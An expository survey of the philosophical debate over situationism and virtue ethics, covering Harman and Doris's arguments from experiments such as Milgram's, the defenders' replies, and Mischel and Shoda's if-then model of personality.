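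Harman sometimes went further. *Virtue Ethics and Moral Psychology* (Upton, 2009) quotes him as saying that there may be no such thing as character and that belief in character traits has no empirical basis. Harman also resisted limiting his claim to most people, because every participant in Milgram's first published experiment was willing to give shocks of up to 300 volts. *The Indeterminacy Paradox* (Vranas, 2004) points out that the learner in that version did not protest until 300 volts. Continuing to that point was therefore much less damning than it would have been in experiment 5, where the learner asked to be released at 150.

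### Why people would believe in traits that do not exist

If most people lack global traits, we need to explain why nearly everyone believes in them. Harman attributed this belief to the fundamental attribution error, a tendency to explain what people do by their character and overlook their situation. Webber summarizes the argument in *Character, Common-Sense, and Expertise*: the ordinary belief in character comes from this error rather than from unbiased observation of people we know well. If so, philosophers can no longer trust their intuitions about character.

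The psychologist Lee Ross named the error in 1977, but the best-known experiment is older. In 1967 Edward Jones and Victor Harris asked people to read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Even when the readers knew that the writers had not chosen their side, they tended to think those who had defended Castro liked him more.

In another example, Milgram described his procedure to people who had not taken part and asked them to predict what would happen. According to Doris, on average they expected to stop at around 150 volts themselves, and nobody expected to go beyond 300. They predicted that at most 1 or 2 percent of other people would reach 450 volts. In experiment 5, 65 percent did, and the average participant went to 360 volts.

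The respondents predicted that almost everyone would refuse, which badly underestimated the pressure of the situation. They overestimated how well ordinary decency holds up under orders, a mistake that even someone who had never thought of people as having different characters could have made. Their error did not come from exaggerating the differences between people.

In *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, Clarke doubts that the laboratory effects are common in ordinary judgments of people and thinks they can be explained in other ways. Jones and Harris's readers knew nothing about a writer except one essay, whereas a woman who calls her brother dishonest may have known him for thirty years, though she can still be wrong. In *Getting to know you*, Westra accepts that decades of research have found several biases in how people judge character.

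Even strong evidence for the attribution error would not show that traits do not exist. People might exaggerate traits that are real but weak, just as people who regularly overestimate distances are still judging real distances. The error could explain why people believe in global traits if other evidence had already shown that belief to be false, so Harman's argument still depends on the experiments.

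### What a compassionate person would do

The first premise requires a standard for how a person with a virtue would act in each experiment. Swanson objects that Doris looks for uniform outward behavior, whereas Aristotle thought of a virtue as a rational disposition to respond to what is good in the circumstances. A compassionate doctor may comfort one patient and speak sharply to another, so an observer who counted kind words would call her inconsistent.

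Virtues also differ in how consistently a person must act on them to have them. Alfano (2013), in *Identifying and Defending the Hard Core of Virtue Ethics*, separates high-fidelity virtues, such as honesty and fidelity, from low-fidelity ones, such as generosity and mercy. Someone who gives to charity at 20 percent of the opportunities may well be charitable, but a man who takes 20 percent of his opportunities to cheat on his wife is not faithful. Helping strangers seems closer to charity than to fidelity, so Doris and Harman built much of their case on behavior that even a good person may often fail to show. Milgram's experiments are different, because a decent person must consistently refuse to torture others.

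Another objection is that a compassionate person may sometimes fail to act compassionately because another virtue takes priority. The seminary student who was running late was trying not to let down the people waiting for him. Milgram's participants may have valued cooperation, and the bystander who heard a woman scream may have trusted the judgment of the man beside him.

That is plausible for the alley, where the student had made a real commitment and could not tell what was wrong with the man in the doorway. It is much less plausible for Milgram's experiments. Vranas argues that participants could trust the experimenter to have a scientific reason for the shocks without having grounds to think the shocks were morally acceptable. In one version, the learner agreed to take part only on condition that the experiment would stop when he asked, and 70 percent of participants still went at least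 halfway up the scale. In another experiment that Vranas cites, Charles Sheridan and Richard King had participants give real shocks to a puppy. It howled and yelped, but 20 of the 26 participants obeyed to the end. Cooperation may be a virtue, but a willingness to cooperate that outweighs concern for this much suffering is a serious moral fault.

Some of the hurried students apparently did not realize that the man might need help. The philosopher John McDowell treats virtue as a kind of perception, a reliable sensitivity to what matters morally, and a defender might say that a person can have this sensitivity and still fail to act well. Doris replies that the students' sensitivity was itself unreliable, because a reminder that they were late was enough to weaken it. He adds that a person with admirable moral perceptions but only average conduct would not be much of an ideal.

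His reply works only if a compassionate person would have recognized the need. When the need is obvious, most people help. In an experiment by Russell Clark and Larry Word (1974), students leaving a test saw a flash of light and heard a technician cry out. He collapsed onto some wires and appeared to be getting an electric shock. All but one of the students helped him. Clark and Word found that fewer people helped when it was unclear what had happened.

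Sabini and Silver's explanation that bystanders fear embarrassment challenges the idea that the situation affected people independently of their beliefs and desires. But they accept that morally unimportant features of a situation influence behavior, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Doris and Harman, writing with Maria Merritt in 2010, replied that such explanations depend on people acting on what they take to be reasons, which a large body of research suggests may be relatively rare (discussed in Kleingeld 2015, *Consistent egoists and situation managers*).

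Someone who leaves an injured woman on the floor to avoid looking foolish has given embarrassment far too much weight. Fear of embarrassment can explain why a person lacks compassion in the demanding sense, but the person still lacks it. The fear does suggest that people may have some other, equally global trait, such as timidity.

### What one observation per person can show

The second premise is that experiments fail to find the expected consistency. But in most of them, researchers observed each person only once. A man who failed to help a woman behind a door might help nearly everyone else he meets, or nobody. Kleingeld, drawing on Webber, notes that testing for a global trait would require following the same people over time, and that almost no such studies exist.

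Hartshorne and May tested the same schoolchildren in several situations, and Mischel and Peake observed students repeatedly. Both studies found only weak correlations between behavior in different situations. In *Errors about errors*, Sreenivasan (2002) makes three objections to how situationists test for traits, which apply even to repeated observations. He argues that researchers overlook how the person understands the situation, include behavior that is only marginally relevant to the trait, and disregard that a virtue is a tendency to respond as one should. For instance, a boy who keeps a stray dime but doesn't cheat on arithmetic tests has not shown that his honesty is limited to those tests if he did not think keeping the dime was stealing.

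Doris can reply that trivial influences are evidence against global traits even when researchers see each person only once. If compassion guides someone's behavior, finding a coin or smelling cookies should make no difference to whether she helps. Alfano stresses that such influences are not temptations. A pleasant smell gives nobody a reason to act, unlike a bribe, which gives a judge a reason to act badly.

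Alfano illustrates the point with Romo, an invented man who would save a stranger from a train, a bull or a murderer, but only when he is in a good mood. Sreenivasan had thought that virtue requires consistency across different kinds of danger but not across other changes. By that standard Romo is courageous, and so is Schlomo, another invented man, who rescues people from the same dangers but only when he is *not* in a good mood. It would be strange to credit both men with the same virtue when they would never act alike. Alfano concludes that a virtue must respond to its characteristic reason, here a person in danger, whatever else changes.

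Observing each person once can also put an upper limit on the share of people who have a global virtue. Suppose a share *c* of the population is compassionate, and compassionate people would help in a certain situation with probability at least *p*. Even if nobody else ever helped, the overall rate of helping would be at least *c* × *p*. So if the actual rate is *h*, then *c* is at most *h*/*p*.

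| Situation | Acted well | Largest possible share of compassionate people if *p* = .8 | If *p* = .5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scream heard beside a passive stranger | 7% | 9% | 14% |
| Late for a talk | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Milgram's experiment 5 (refused before the end) | 35% | 44% | 70% |

On the stricter standard, each result implies that most people are not compassionate, even though nobody was observed twice. This weakens the single-observation objection. But the limits are estimates from small samples. One of the ten late students helped, but the true rate could be as high as about 45 percent, which would raise the limit in the second row from 13 to 56 percent. The calculation also assumes that the situation called for help. If a compassionate person could reasonably have missed the man in the alley or put the appointment first, *p* would be lower there and the limit higher.

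The same reasoning applies to vice. In the experiment with the scream, 70 percent of people who were alone tried to help. If a callous person has at least a .8 probability of doing nothing, at most 38 percent of people could be callous. In the experiment with the technician's accident, the maximum would be close to zero.

These limits do not apply to every global trait. Kleingeld imagines a politician who helps people in need when cameras are present and ignores them otherwise. Doris would say that she has at most a local trait of helping in front of cameras. But she consistently serves her own interests, and cameras matter to those interests even though they are irrelevant to whether a victim needs help. Her egoism is a global trait that produces good behavior in some situations and bad behavior in others.

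In their 2010 article, Merritt, Doris and Harman drew the broader conclusion that robust traits do not typically order behavior. Kleingeld's example shows why the experiments do not establish this. They are evidence against widespread compassion and widespread cruelty, but egoists, cowards and lazy people would also help in some conditions and not in others, so people who behave well only sometimes can still have a consistent character. Kleingeld does not say that most people are egoists, since showing this would require observing the same people in many settings.

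### The argument after the failed replications

Psychologists have since tried to replicate many of the field's well-known experiments and have often failed. Alfano observes that the failures have been worst where the philosophical challenge seemed most serious. In 2013 he still listed weather, smells and sounds among the influences that made trouble for virtue ethics. He now thinks that large replication projects have seriously undermined confidence in many such effects, especially those that depend on subtly priming people with an idea or reframing a question. If these effects were large and common, people would often act for no reason, good or bad.

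In the original dime experiment, finding a coin raised helping by 84 percentage points, so at least 84 of every 100 callers would have acted differently if their luck had been different. A result like that would directly support a claim about most people. The average effect of good mood in later research is much smaller, equivalent to a rise from 37 to 63 percent. That could happen if mood made a difference to only 26 people in 100, while the other 74 helped or refused regardless of how they felt.

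Hurry, unresponsive bystanders and authority still seem to affect behavior, but at least partly by giving people reasons. Someone who is late has an appointment to keep. A calm stranger provides some evidence that nothing is wrong. An experimenter who insists that the work must continue appeals to a promise and to his own expertise, even though neither justifies the shocks. Merritt, Doris and Harman replied to Sabini and Silver that people seldom act on what they take to be reasons, but that claim now has less support.

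Failed replications have done less damage to the claim that most people lack the virtue of compassion. Milgram's main finding still supports that claim, and Doris continues to defend the finding in later work with Laura Niemi and Edouard Machery. Obedience was always a somewhat awkward example of a trivial influence, because pressure from a determined authority in a laboratory is not trivial, unlike finding a coin. But Milgram's finding is still good evidence that ordinary decency can fail under pressure without any threat.

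Alfano criticizes many defenders of virtue just as harshly. He thinks they spent years reinterpreting a few famous experiments, or declaring evidence irrelevant in principle, when they should have checked whether the results were sound. If a theory can explain away any result, it can't be used to predict what people will do.

### Four accounts of the same behavior

Suppose a woman stops on Sunday to help a stranger who has collapsed in the park, but on Monday she hurries past another on her way to work. Philosophers who agree that she lacks full compassion disagree about what she has instead.

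Doris would say that she has local traits. She might be, in Upton's phrase, "ambling-along-compassionate", which doesn't indicate how she behaves when she is late. This description stays close to what observers have seen and may predict what she will do next Sunday. Alfano finds two problems with it. Ordinary virtues correspond to reasons, such as another person's need, whereas local traits also depend on morally unimportant circumstances. There may also be so many local traits that nobody could learn what they all are.

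The shortage of repeated observations also weakens the case for local traits. An experiment that observes each seminary student once cannot show that any of them would reliably stop when not in a hurry. Doris's example of a person who reliably helps after finding a dime now looks especially doubtful. The best evidence for local traits comes from studies that tested people repeatedly, such as Hartshorne and May's comparison of the same pupils' copying in March and October.

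In *Virtue, Vice, and Situationism* (2018), Bates and Kleingeld propose that many people have global vices that involve no malice, such as laziness, cowardice and selfishness. On this view, the woman stopped on Sunday because she had to give up little to do so, and hurried past on Monday because she would have had to give up more. How much she would have to give up should then also predict whether she helps her colleagues, her neighbors and her family. The proposal can therefore be tested, which is a point in its favor.

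Some experiments seem to count against widespread cowardice. In 1975 Thomas Moriarty staged thefts of a radio or suitcase on a beach and in a restaurant. When the owner had asked someone nearby to watch the item, all 18 people asked chased and stopped the thief. When the owner had asked only for a light or made some other small request, 5 of 44 did. Those who had agreed to keep watch risked a fight for a stranger's property. Perhaps they were more afraid of facing the owner afterward. If so, the same fear of embarrassment that kept people passive in Latané and Rodin's laboratory made them act bravely on the beach.

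Miller proposes that most people have mixed traits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are global traits that combine morally positive and negative dispositions, and are neither good enough to be virtues nor bad enough to be vices. The woman might be disposed to help when she feels someone's distress, but also to hold back when helping could make her look foolish or make her late. She would have both dispositions in the park and at the office. A mixed trait can therefore explain both why people chased the thief and why the bystanders stayed silent.

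This flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any pattern of helping fits a mixture of good and bad dispositions unless the theory specifies beforehand which will prevail. Mixed traits differ from local ones only if the same fear or sympathy affects a person in many kinds of situations, and experiments that test each person only once cannot show this.

*In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* considers what these theories imply for everyday opinions of people. If most people have only local traits, calling someone honest or kind will usually be inaccurate. Mixed traits raise a similar doubt, because a person whom others call kind would lack the virtue of kindness. The paper answers that ordinary standards for virtue have a limited social scope. People who call a friend compassionate may not be predicting how the friend would treat strangers, so evidence about how the friend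 treats strangers would not show that they were wrong.

Vranas calls a person fragmented if they do or would behave deplorably in an open-ended variety of situations and admirably in another. He counts acts as deplorable if they are seriously blameworthy and as admirable if they go well beyond duty. His examples of deplorable behavior come from Milgram's experiment and the Stanford prison study. His examples of admirable behavior come from Moriarty's staged thefts and Clark and Word's staged accident, in which about 71 percent of the students who helped separated the technician from the wires, at some risk to themselves.

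Different people took part in these experiments, so the results do not show directly that most individuals are fragmented. Vranas estimates that 64 percent of people would obey in Milgram's experiment while believing the shocks were real. If about 70 percent of people would rescue the technician themselves, then at least 34 percent of people would do both, but those who would do both need not be a majority. Vranas argues from a longer list of situations, which he thinks psychologists could extend indefinitely, and calculates that at least about 71 percent of people are fragmented.

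His evidence for deplorable behavior has since weakened. The Stanford study no longer counts for much because its guards were coached. The 64 percent figure also includes participants who thought the shocks were probably real but had some doubts. Counting only those who said they fully believed in the shocks would reduce it to roughly 40 percent.

Vranas then argues that a fragmented person is neither good nor bad nor anything in between, but indeterminate. He compares such a person to a lake with many hot areas and many cold ones, which does not have a mild temperature. He rejects judging character the way schools calculate grades, with enough admirable acts outweighing the deplorable ones, because someone who regularly did terrible things could then count as good. He also rejects the harsher view that a wide range of deplorable behavior makes a person bad whatever else they do.

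Vranas admits a problem with his own view. He imagines "Schitler", a dictator who has millions of people murdered but also behaves admirably in a great variety of situations. The view implies that Schitler is neither good nor bad, and most people would sooner reject the view than accept that. Vranas considers amending it so that extremely deplorable behavior in many situations does make a person bad, which would not change his conclusion about ordinary people.

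*Against Moral Character Evaluations* (Vranas 2009) makes a claim about knowledge. If most people are fragmented, an observer should start by thinking that any particular person probably is, and ordinary acquaintance does little to change that probability. If 71 of every 100 people are fragmented, and 64 of those 71 and all 29 of the others have always been pleasant to their neighbors, a pleasant neighbor still has a 69 percent chance of being fragmented. Seeing the neighbor under real pressure would be better evidence, but most people never see their neighbors in a situation like Milgram's experiments.

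## What the argument implies for virtue ethics

If Doris and Harman are right that few people have global virtues, virtue ethics may face two objections, and a defender could answer one without answering the other. The first is that it rests on a false psychology, because it credits people with traits they lack. The second is that it gives poor practical guidance, because people who try to follow it behave worse than they would with some other method.

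Neither charge follows from the experiments alone. A singing manual isn't wrong about good singing just because most people sing badly. It would be wrong if it promised that anyone who did the exercises would sing in tune, and useless if the exercises didn't improve anyone's singing. Doris accepts that a theory can describe people inaccurately and still be right about how they should live.

Harman mainly argued that virtue ethics rests on a false psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he took Aristotelian virtue ethics to presuppose that people differ in their character traits and that these differences help explain what they do. Doris made a similar case in 1998, but in *Lack of Character* (2002) he seemed more concerned that virtue ethics has little practical relevance for people without virtues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* (2006)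 describes a more cautious use of such evidence, which is to compare theories. A theory with a poorly supported psychology becomes less attractive than its rivals, though the evidence alone may not eliminate it.

### Virtue as a rare achievement

Defenders of Aristotelian virtue ethics most often reply that virtue was always supposed to be rare. This claim long predates the experiments. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle writes that "the many naturally obey fear, not shame". He says most people avoid bad acts because of the penalties, pursue whatever pleases them, and have no idea of what is fine because they have never tasted it.

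Studies of private cheating suggest that Aristotle was too harsh on most people. People who rolled dice in secret had no penalty to fear, yet on average they cheated far less than they could have. Part of their motive was to look honest, which is closer to shame than to fear. Still, someone who expects few people to be virtuous has no reason to be surprised by Milgram's results, so the reply largely rebuts the charge that virtue ethics rests on false psychology.

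Doris answers that the reply takes away much of virtue ethics' appeal. Aristotle thought that most people could acquire virtue unless they were incapable of learning it, and said the purpose of his inquiry was to become good, not just to know what goodness is. Modern Aristotelians likewise write about moral education as if it could produce virtue, or something close to it. Alasdair MacIntyre argued that the science of behavior needs a theory of the virtues, but virtues can't explain much of what people do if hardly anyone has them.

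Even if virtue is rare, it could still be useful as a model. Lawrence Blum holds that very few people can become moral exemplars, however hard they try, but that thinking about exemplars helps the rest of us do better. Doris points out that this is an empirical claim. It needs evidence that ideals of virtue improve behavior more than, say, the ideal of doing one's duty, and he finds no such evidence in the work he discusses.

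A morality of exemplars may also lose an advantage that virtue ethics claimed over its rivals. Critics such as Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams complained that people who act on a moral theory become alienated from their own motives. A man who helps his sister because a calculation favors it seems to lack the concern of a man who can't bear to see her suffer. Drawing on the philosopher Maria Merritt, Ratti argues in *Virtue Ethics, Exemplars, and Social Psychology* that an ethics based solely on exemplars is as abstract as the theories it was meant to improve on. Under such an ethics, the brother helps because an admirable person would, rather than out of direct concern for his sister.

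Doris discusses a reply to this worry from Williams, that kind people seldom think about kindness when they act. They think "she needs it" or "it will stop the pain". But this describes someone who is already kind. A person who has to consult the ideal because they lack the trait can't yet rely on having such thoughts, so the worry remains for the very people the exemplar was meant to help.

Alfano also argues that virtue ethics, even if it does not assume that people are already virtuous, assumes that they have at least the potential to respond to the considerations a virtuous person would notice. That assumption would be doubtful too if morally irrelevant influences mostly drove people's conduct. The failed replications have since weakened this objection.

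### Practical wisdom and the person's own outlook

Other defenders say that Doris and Harman attacked the wrong kind of trait. Rachana Kamtekar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes virtues as "dispositions to respond appropriately—in judgment, feeling, and action—to one's situation". In her view, they require practical wisdom, a disposition to deliberate well about what contributes to a good life as a whole. Julia Annas similarly holds that a virtue is a disposition that works through a person's reasoning rather than a mindless habit.

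On this account, a virtuous person is consistent by the standard of their own values, goals and plans, but may look inconsistent to others. For example, a woman might lend money to one brother and refuse the other, who gambles, out of the same concern for their welfare. An observer who only counted loans would conclude that her generosity is unreliable.

This is a good point about what researchers should measure, but it doesn't cover the most troubling results. Milgram quoted an observer who watched a poised businessman turn into a stuttering wreck within 20 minutes. The man pushed his fist into his forehead, muttered "Oh God, let's stop it", and obeyed to the end. He was doing something terrible by his own standards, so we can see the inconsistency without reconstructing his outlook. Other obedient participants were calmer, and one of them reportedly said that the experiment hadn't bothered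 him. He may have acted consistently with his outlook, but that wouldn't make his character good.

Consistency with one's own outlook is not enough for virtue, since Kleingeld's politician, who helps people only in front of cameras, is also consistent in this way. Kamtekar has to answer that the outlook must be wise as well as stable, and practical wisdom is surely harder to acquire than a habit of lending money. Her reply therefore leads back to the view that virtue is rare, and to the doubts about what a rare virtue can do for ordinary people.

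An observer could also explain away any failure by inventing a suitable outlook afterward. To avoid this, researchers would have to find out how people understand their situations before seeing how they act. Nancy Snow and Daniel Russell have turned to a psychological model built on if–then patterns of behavior for help with this problem.

### Virtue as a way of seeing

John McDowell's account of virtue as a reliable sensitivity to what matters morally might seem to make virtue ethics easier to defend. If virtue consists in seeing a situation rightly, a low rate of helping doesn't directly show that people lack it.

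But McDowell would probably agree with Doris that good perception without good conduct is a poor ideal, since he holds that virtue "issues in nothing but right conduct". In his view, seeing another's need properly silences the temptation to walk on. A virtuous person does not weigh the need against the inconvenience of helping, because the inconvenience no longer counts as a reason at all. By this standard, Milgram's businessman did not see his situation as a virtuous person would, despite his obvious distress. This account explains his failure, but it also sets a higher standard for virtue than the one Doris used.

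Doris doubts that moral perception would be reliable across situations anyway. He cites the psychologist Stephen Ceci, who found that even intellectual skills often fail to carry over to closely related tasks. For example, people who are good at classroom mathematics may not be much better than others at similar calculations at work. Doris suspects that the ability to notice moral demands often fails to carry over too. This is only an analogy, but it fits the hurried seminary students who apparently never noticed the man's distress fairly well.

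McDowell's account is more helpful as advice. In Toi and Batson's experiment, students were much more likely to help an injured classmate when they were told to imagine how she felt. Evidently, what people attend to strongly affects whether they help, and others can direct their attention. But a virtuous person would have to direct their own attention without being told to.

### Virtues that other people help to sustain

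Merritt questions an assumption that Aristotle and Doris share, that a real virtue must hold firm mainly because of something inside the person. She proposes a conception of virtue modeled on that of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who valued traits for being useful or agreeable to those who have them and to others. On this view, a person's honesty or kindness needs to last, but it is no less valuable if steady friends and decent colleagues are a large part of why it lasts.

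Hume's approach also puts less weight on wisdom. The philosopher Lorenzo Greco contrasts Aristotle's wise person, who perceives what a situation requires and acts accordingly, with Hume's virtuous person, who needs no special intellectual faculty to become virtuous. A bookkeeper may be honest because she grew up among people who disliked cheating and went to work for a firm where nobody cheats, even if she has no unusually clear view of the good life.

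The differences between school classes in the Character Education Inquiry are consistent with this view. If a teacher or a group tradition produced them, as Hartshorne and May suspected, much of the children's honesty depended on the people around them.

A virtue that depends on social support may give way just when it is most needed. Doris mentions Eduard Wirths, a German doctor who secretly went on treating Jewish patients after the Nazi government had made it illegal. Wirths later became a doctor at Auschwitz and a war criminal. Perhaps he once had a socially supported virtue and lost it with the support, but many people would say that what he did at Auschwitz shows he never had the virtue. *Virtue ethics and situationism* objects more generally that the more psychologically plausible accounts of character lower the standard for virtue until it is no longer exemplary. It instead defines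 virtue as proper deliberation that a person can sustain for themselves, which restores the high standard but again raises the question of how many people could meet it.

Merritt can accept that virtue as she conceives it is fragile. Someone who knows that her honesty depends on her colleagues has a strong reason to choose them carefully and to leave a firm that is becoming dishonest. She also has a reason to care about the state of her institutions, which an ethics of self-sufficient character easily neglects.

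Edward Slingerland finds a further alternative in early Confucian ethics, which gave a central place to *li*, or ritual (everyday courtesies as well as ceremonies). According to *Power, Situation, and Character*, rituals change a situation in ways that produce good behavior directly and also cultivate virtue over time. Children who are required to greet guests politely behave well right away, and the hope is that respect eventually becomes second nature. Merritt allows outside support to remain part of the virtue indefinitely, whereas the Confucian account also treats it as training. Whether the training works is an empirical question that the experiments on helping and obedience can't settle, because they did not follow anyone through years of practice.

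### An invitation to dinner

Doris uses an example to test the practical value of relying on character. A colleague you have long flirted with invites you to a dinner with excellent food and wine while your spouse is out of town. You sincerely value fidelity and don't want an affair. You could go and trust yourself to behave, or you could decline.

Doris thinks you should decline the dinner invitation. To do so, you need to doubt only your ability to act on your values once you are there, not the values themselves. The decision is also much easier to get right over the phone than at the end of the evening, because you are calm and the temptation is still remote.

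People can easily underestimate the risk of going. Suppose you have a 95 percent chance of behaving well on any one evening of this kind. If the evenings are independent, the chance of at least one lapse over ten of them is 1 − .95^10, or about 40 percent. Fidelity requires a higher success rate than 95 percent, though that rate would be excellent for generosity.

People's confidence is often misplaced. Doris cites a study by Ziva Kunda and Richard Nisbett, who asked people to suppose that one person had been more honest than another in one situation. Participants estimated about an 80 percent chance that the same person would be more honest in the next situation. The observed correlation of .23 implies a chance of less than 60 percent. The people who predicted their own behavior in Milgram's experiment were similarly overconfident.

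A virtue ethicist may say that none of this undermines the ideal of virtue, since a faithful person could attend the dinner without danger. In reply, Doris distinguishes imitating an ideal person from taking that person's advice. He borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Smith, who took it from Gary Watson. After losing a hard game of squash, an ideally rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. The actual loser is so angry that he will hit his opponent with the racket if he goes near him. His ideal self would advise him to force a smile and leave.

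Imitating a virtuous person can therefore produce a worse result than following a less admirable policy. Socrates could sit through a party untroubled by temptation, but a dinner guest who copies him may give in to it. Doris concludes that a good adviser has to know the psychology of situations. That seems right, but an Aristotelian can readily accept it. The *Nicomachean Ethics* tells readers to notice which errors they are prone to, pull hard in the opposite direction and be especially wary of pleasure. Doris's advice counts against overconfidence in one's character, but Aristotle's theory doesn't recommend such overconfidence.

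### Choosing situations well

Kleingeld reports that situationists recommend shifting moral education from developing character to managing situations. People would learn to avoid situations in which they are likely to behave badly and seek out those in which they behave well. Schools and employers could do some of this for them. For example, a teacher who takes the answer key when leaving the room prevents much cheating, although this does not make the pupils more honest.

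Doris admits that this approach has limits. Someone who has read about Milgram's experiments will probably not be fooled by a very similar one, but may fail to recognize the same pressure in a seminar or a business meeting. People also cannot always choose their situations. Emergencies come without warning, and some duties require people to go where temptation is strong. A tax inspector, for example, has to deal with rich businesses that might offer bribes.

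Kleingeld counts what she calls situation managers as a problem for situationism, and she may be right. Even when tired or flattered, a person who manages situations well has to spot moral hazards at work, at home and among friends, and care enough about behaving well to give up pleasant evenings for it. A disposition to do all that looks very much like a global trait. *Power, Situation, and Character* makes a similar point from a Confucian perspective, treating ritual both as a way of arranging situations and as the virtue of arranging them skillfully.

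Doris has a reasonable partial answer. Declining a dinner invitation by phone takes much less self-control than resisting temptation at the table, so people might manage it without a trait robust enough to hold up at the dinner. They can also set up safeguards once and leave them in place, for example by having a colleague countersign every payment. But somebody has to want the safeguard and maintain it after it becomes a nuisance.

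So managing situations still requires character, but of a more modest kind. It is closer to what Aristotle called continence, the self-control of a person who still feels the wrong desires but acts well anyway. It is an open question whether people who protect themselves against one temptation also protect themselves against others.

### Blame and responsibility

If people lack stable characters, it may seem unfair to blame them for what they do. This thought goes back to Hume, who in some passages held people responsible only for actions that come from something lasting in them. Doris notes that Hume elsewhere seems to require only that we judge the motive or intention behind an act. People can still have motives and intentions if situationism is true. A man who pockets the contents of a lost wallet intends to keep the money, whether or not he would also cheat on a test.

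The experiments also do not show that people were unable to act otherwise. Some of Milgram's participants refused to go on, and no one threatened the rest. Doris cites the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton's finding that doctors at Auschwitz could avoid taking part in atrocities without suffering for it. When most people fail under some pressure, one person's failure is weaker evidence of how he differs from others, but the act is just as wrong.

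Some of the findings do bear on blame. A hurrying student who never realized that a man needed help did not decide to ignore him, and so deserves less blame than one who realized it and walked on. The philosopher Hilary Bok suggests that some of Milgram's participants were so torn that they never made a decision and let the situation determine what they did. If so, their fault differed from that of people who chose to obey.

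Doris would place some of the blame on an earlier decision. The dinner guest who gives in at midnight may have had little self-control left by then, but he had plenty when he accepted the invitation, and he knew why he was tempted to accept. Doris thinks people have a duty to consider how situations are likely to affect them, and can be at fault for carelessness about it. Blaming them is fair only if they could have foreseen the danger. Milgram's participants had answered an advertisement for a study of memory and could not have known what they would be asked to do.

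### Which forms of virtue ethics are affected

The case against global virtues counts most strongly against theories that expect an ordinary good upbringing to give most people firm virtues and that use those virtues to explain everyday conduct. It also counts against advising people to do whatever a virtuous person would do, regardless of their own weaknesses.

The situationist argument does not affect a theory that uses the virtuous person only as a standard for right action, because such a theory makes no claim about how many virtuous people there are. It must still show that its ideal guides people better than the alternatives do, but Kantian and utilitarian theories must show the same of theirs. Kamtekar's and McDowell's accounts remain viable as descriptions of an excellence that few people reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that virtue ethics need not be Aristotelian.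 Merritt's Humean version and Slingerland's Confucian one are compatible with nearly everything Doris says about the power of situations, but they depend on whether good company and long practice actually keep people honest and kind.

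## If–then signatures and traits as distributions of behavior

Kamtekar's defense of virtue depends on finding out how people understand their situations and whether their behavior then follows a steady pattern. Psychologists had their own reasons to study this. Few still disputed that a person's behavior varies greatly between occasions, so they asked what kind of stable personality could produce such variation. Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda answered that the changes themselves form a pattern characteristic of the person. William Fleeson answered that each person's behavior varies widely around an average that stays almost the same from week to week.

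### A fixed system behind changing behavior

In *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (1995), Mischel and Shoda describe personality as a network of five kinds of unit. Encodings are the categories a person uses to make sense of people and events, such as "insult" or "joke". Expectancies and beliefs include what the person thinks will happen if they act. Affects are feelings, including bodily reactions. Goals and values cover what the person wants and wants to avoid. Competencies and plans cover what the person can do and how they regulate their own behavior.

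Features of a situation activate some of these units, inhibit others and have no effect on the rest. The active units then activate or inhibit other units connected to them, and this eventually produces behavior. Mischel and Shoda give the example of someone waiting for the results of medical tests. She notices details that suggest bad news and reads them as a threat to her health, which makes her anxious. Anxiety makes her look for more such details. She also comes to believe that she can't control what happens, so she expects the worst and starts to protect herself against it. Another patient in the same waiting room might have the same thoughts available but read a magazine instead, because the connections between those thoughts are much weaker.

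The strengths of these connections differ between people but stay much the same within each person across situations. That is how a fixed system can produce changing behavior. Suppose a woman becomes irritated when she thinks people are ignoring her, and a man becomes irritated when people tell him personal stories. In an office where everyone keeps to themselves, she is irritable and he is content. The reverse is true at a lunch where everyone confides in everyone else. Their personalities are the same in both places, and over a month the two may be irritable equally often.

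An if–then signature is a stable pattern in how a person's behavior varies from one kind of situation to another. To find one, a psychologist has to sort situations by what they mean to the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who becomes defensive when he feels criticized, both at the bowling alley and at the office. Anyone who sorted his week by location would find him defensive at the bowling alley one evening and relaxed there the next, and might attribute the difference to chance rather than to whether he felt criticized.

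Mischel and Shoda also simulated 100 people, each with a different set of connections, in 15 situations. Most of the simulated people showed stable if–then patterns. They also differed in their average level of behavior, although nothing in the program represented a general trait. This shows that people could differ in how aggressive they are overall without having a single inner quantity of aggressiveness, though a simulation can't show that real people work this way. Mischel and Shoda also note that the degree of stability depended on how much unpredictability they built in.

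### Aggression at a summer camp

In 1929 Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys at a summer camp. He had kept daily records of how outgoing each boy was in 21 situations. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, reports that the average correlation between situations was only about .14, and that the shock of this result eventually led Newcomb to leave the study of personality for social psychology. More than half a century later, Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright went to another summer camp to look for order in the kind of variation that had discouraged Newcomb.

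Their camp was a residential treatment program for children aged 7 to 13 with behavior problems, especially aggression and poor self-control. To learn which differences between situations mattered to the people there, the researchers first asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and collected the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Most of these conditions concerned whether an interaction was pleasant or unpleasant and whether the other person was a child or an adult. From this the researchers chose five kinds of situation: another child teased or provoked the camper, another child made a friendly approach, an adult gave praise, an adult gave a warning, or an adult punished the camper with time out from the group's activity.

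Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks. Nearly all children are more aggressive when someone teases them than when someone praises them, which would make everyone's pattern look alike. The researchers therefore scored each child against the rest of the camp in each situation separately. A score of 0 meant the child was as aggressive as the average camper in that situation, and a score of 1 meant one standard deviation more aggressive.

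They then divided each child's encounters into two sets, drew up a profile from each, and correlated the two. If children differed only in their general level of aggression and the rest was chance, these correlations would average zero.

| Behavior | Average stability over all five situations | Over the three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
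| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |
| Physical aggression | not calculated | .32 |

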